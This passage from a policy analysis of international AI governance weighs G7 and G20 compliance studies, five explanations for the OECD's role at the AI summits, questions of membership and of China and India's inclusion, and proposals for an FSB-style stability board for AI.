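| Members account for their own progress | 19 | 4 | +0.64 | 82.0 |
| Timeline | 197 | 17 | +0.37 | 68.5 |
| Engagement with international organizations | 293 | 21 | +0.36 | 68.0 |
| Priority placement in the text | 133 | 12 | +0.32 | 66.0 |
| Internal mandate | 85 | 1 | +0.25 | 62.5 |
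| Numerical target | 42 | 2 | +0.21 | 60.5 |
| External mandate | 46 | 0 | None | None |

Commitments that involve an international organization did about as well as those with a timeline, but the researchers had assessed only 21 of the 293, or 7 percent. They had assessed none in the external mandate category, which sounds most like a tasking. Commitments on which members report their own progress scored highest, but that score is based on four cases.

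The table also has no figure for commitments without a catalyst, so a reader can't tell whether 68 percent is good. Rapson and Kirton (2024) report in *AI for Global Governance* that members fully met 54 percent of G20 commitments and 62 percent of G7 ones. The G20 average would convert to 77 percent if all the remaining cases were partial successes and 54 percent if they were all failures. The 68 percent falls between the two, so it could be above or below the usual result.

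Rapson and Kirton, who work with G20 and G7 research groups at the University of Toronto, used a much larger sample of 7,940 assessments of G20 members and 5,994 of G7 members, covering summits up to 2021. They ran a regression to estimate how each feature of a summit or a promise changed the chance of compliance, holding the other features constant.

For the G20, a ministerial meeting before the summit raised compliance by 55 percent, a meeting afterwards by 49 percent and stronger language by 37 percent. Compliance was 40 percent lower for commitments that mentioned a date, although timelines had seemed fairly helpful in the smaller study. These figures make sense only as changes in the odds, although the article presents them as effects on probability. The reported increase for promises on macroeconomic policy is 110 percent, and a probability of 54 percent can't more than double. If the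 figures are changes in the odds, a meeting before the summit would raise a commitment's chance of full compliance from 54 percent to about 65 percent.

The article reports no separate result for commitments that name an international organization. It does report that members complied better than usual with commitments on macroeconomic policy, financial regulation and tax, the three fields where the IMF, the FSB and the OECD do most for the G20. The organizations' work may partly explain this. But finance ministries run all three subjects, meet more often than most other ministries, and may also make promises that are easier to keep.

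A simple comparison can't show whether naming an organization improves compliance, because leaders may name one when a project is already going well or when it is in trouble. The researchers also assess the commitments they consider important, which are not a random sample. All the features in Rapson and Kirton's regressions together explain only 8.3 percent of the variation in G20 compliance and 7.3 percent in the G7's. Showing that the OECD or the IMF improves compliance would require comparing similar promises by the same governments, some with an organization attached and some without.

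### Five explanations of the OECD's part

The OECD has supplied the AI summits with reports, speakers and an audience for its own projects. There are at least five possible reasons, and each would leave different traces in the record:

| Explanation | Dates | Wording | Money | Reporting lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summits lack staff | OECD work starts after one summit and is due by the next | Requests with deadlines | Hosts or participants pay for it | The OECD reports to the next summit |
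| Governments brought a habit from the G7 | G7 requests come first, and G7 hosts use the OECD most | Phrases from G7 texts | G7 members pay | The OECD reports to the G7 |
| The OECD acted on its own initiative | Projects start earlier and come out during a summit | Summits welcome the work or ignore it | The OECD's ordinary budget | Staff report to the OECD's own members |
| No other organization was acceptable | Governments try others first | Texts open the OECD's work to non-members | Non-members contribute | The OECD reports to a wider group, with China in it |
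| The reliance is smaller than supposed | The OECD's calendar would look similar without the summits | Few mentions and no requests | No money for summit work | No line to the summits |

The summits lack staff, but the hosts have mostly solved the problem themselves. Britain set up a new secretariat for the science report, although it is an OECD member and could have proposed giving the OECD the job. The best evidence that a lack of staff makes the summits rely on international organizations is the guide to retraining workers that the OECD and the International Labour Organization prepared for New Delhi, perhaps at India's request, but one guide in four summits is far less than the IMF does for the G20.

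The G7's habit of asking the OECD for work explains the Hiroshima framework well but the AI summits poorly. The G7 started the Hiroshima process before the first summit. Britain and France are both G7 members, yet neither country's summit text contained a request for OECD work. The OECD was most active at the New Delhi summit, even though India belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

The OECD's own initiative accounts for much more. It adopted its AI principles in 2019, and it counts AI incidents all year. The index and the guidance for companies that it released during the New Delhi summit both support its own standards. An organization that wants a role in AI policy has good reason to present its work at a meeting attended by ministers and journalists. The Hiroshima framework is a mixed case, because the G7 asked for it but the OECD opened it to companies three days before the Paris summit.

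The fourth explanation, that governments turned to the OECD because no other organization could do the work, has the least support. If it were true, they would probably not have backed a UN scientific panel in Paris. The OECD also doesn't suit every government, since China is not a member. The explanation fits tax better, because no other organization had comparable staff and rules in that field.

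The remaining possibility is that the AI summits rely on the OECD only a little, and the wording of their declarations strongly supports this. The declarations contain one sentence welcoming the OECD's role, two passing mentions of it and no requests to it. They provide it with no money and don't require it to report back. OECD staff answer to the OECD's members, to the G7 for the Hiroshima process, and to the council of the Global Partnership on AI for the partnership's work.

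The third and fifth explanations together fit the record best. The OECD uses the summits to present work that it does mainly for others, and hosts welcome it. The evidence about money is the weakest, because a host can pay for a paper without mentioning it in a declaration. A contract or letter in which a host commissioned work from the OECD would strengthen the first explanation, particularly if later hosts did the same.

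### Members and a rota

The G7 and the G20 have defined memberships, whereas the AI summits have guest lists that change with the host. Nobody can hold a government to a promise made by a group it may not have joined, and a troika works badly if the participants change as often as the chair.

Membership of the older forums can change, however. In *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) argue that informal bodies have an advantage because they can add or drop members without a permanent commitment. They give Russia's entry to the G8 and later expulsion as the most striking example. The AI summits could therefore acquire members without a treaty, perhaps starting with the core group that Velasco and colleagues proposed.

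Governments would find it difficult to agree on the criteria for joining a core group. A test based on AI capabilities would favour the United States and China, while one based on regulation would favour the European Union. The G7 avoided this problem by starting with six governments that invited one another. A core group could begin in the same way, but around 90 governments and organizations have endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and some of them would object to being demoted to guests.

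### Work between the summits

When G20 leaders agree on something, finance deputies and working groups can take it up within weeks. Manulak and Snidal describe this as a combination of hierarchy and networks. Leaders decide what they want, and the responsible ministries work out the details directly with their counterparts abroad. This arrangement needs little central staff because the ministries already have the expertise.

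The AI summits bring leaders and ministers together for a few days a year, but officials do much less work between summits than they do in the G7 and G20. The closest equivalent is the network of AI safety institutes, which already brings technical officials together between summits. The interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues want would add ministers to this work.

The compliance figures give this proposal some support. Rapson and Kirton found higher G7 compliance where ministers met before the summit and where the group had formed a body of officials on the same subject. Having such a body was associated with 22 percent higher odds of full compliance, which would lift a 62 percent chance to about 67 percent. This may be partly because governments tend to create these bodies for subjects they already care about. China was not in the network of institutes in early 2025, so some of the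 work would need another meeting.

### China and India outside the OECD

Vabulas and Snidal distinguish three ways governments use informal bodies when power shifts between countries. Established powers use the G7 to preserve their position. Rising powers use BRICS, a group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, to press for a larger share of power. Both use the G20 to accommodate one another. The AI summits resemble the G20 in this respect, since the United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley and in New Delhi. If the OECD became the summits' secretariat, China, which is not an OECD member, would have reason to see them as another G7.

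The OECD can answer that it has included non-members before, with both countries taking part in the tax talks and India in the Global Partnership on AI. For India, then, the objection is mainly about status and can be met by giving the country a seat.

China's case is harder. To join the partnership, it would have to accept the OECD's AI principles, which might be possible because it endorsed the G20's version in 2019. But any one of 46 governments could block its entry. A separate AI framework would be easier for China to join if every country could enter before the rules were written and, as in the tax talks, on the same conditions.

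### Companies and the speed of change

G20 promises mostly apply to the governments that make them. The most specific promises at the AI summits came from companies, which don't belong to the forum and can withdraw when they like. The OECD has no power over them, and neither does a summit host unless the companies operate in its territory.

Financial regulation has a similar problem, because what matters is how banks behave. The FSB responds by reviewing the governments that regulate them. According to Hagebölling, the FSB writes few standards itself and mainly selects and promotes those of specialized bodies, many of them private. AI summits could likewise select and promote testing methods developed by companies and institutes, then ask each government which ones its law requires. The review would still depend heavily on the United States and China, where most of the leading developers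 are based.

The speed at which AI changes is another obstacle. The Basel III rules for banks will have taken nearly twenty years to put in place, but a bank in 2026 still does broadly what it did in 2010. Rules for AI that took as long would describe systems nobody uses any more. Velasco and colleagues add that the first hosts knew the subject well and later ones may not.

One reply is to keep the principles constant and revise the details often. The reviewers led by Randal Quarles recently gave the FSB similar advice for new risks. The OECD did this on a small scale when it replaced the Hiroshima questionnaire after 15 months. Frequent revision works for a voluntary questionnaire, but legislatures are slower, and a company that has just complied with one standard will resist the next.

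### A stability board for AI

Some writers would rather create a new organization than extend the OECD's work. In *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (2019), Robert Fay of the Canadian think tank CIGI proposed a Digital Stability Board modeled on the FSB. His main concern was data and online platforms.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). Their Geotechnology Stability Board would bring together national regulators and international standard-setters to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading. They proposed a separate body to assess the science and another to manage competition between the United States and China. Suleyman was running an AI company when the article appeared, so he had a stake in how governments regulated the industry.

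Several of the objections to the OECD would not apply to a board of this kind. China and India could be founding members, as they were when the G20 created the FSB. A permanent staff would keep the files and prepare the reviews, and the chair could serve for several years. The board could start small, since the FSB manages with 40 people.

But the FSB had advantages that an AI board would lack. It inherited a working secretariat and a sponsor to pay for it. Its members already had legal powers over the banks they supervised, whereas many AI safety institutes can test a model only if the company agrees. The FSB could also rely on the IMF and the World Bank for assessments in more than 150 countries. No universal organization inspects AI regulation in this way. The UN's new scientific panel might supply some of the credibility, but it studies the technology, not what governments do about it.

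The FSB also takes its political direction from the G20. A board for AI would need a similar group of governments to set its priorities, approve its budget and read its reports. The AI summits can't easily be that group while each host decides whom to invite.
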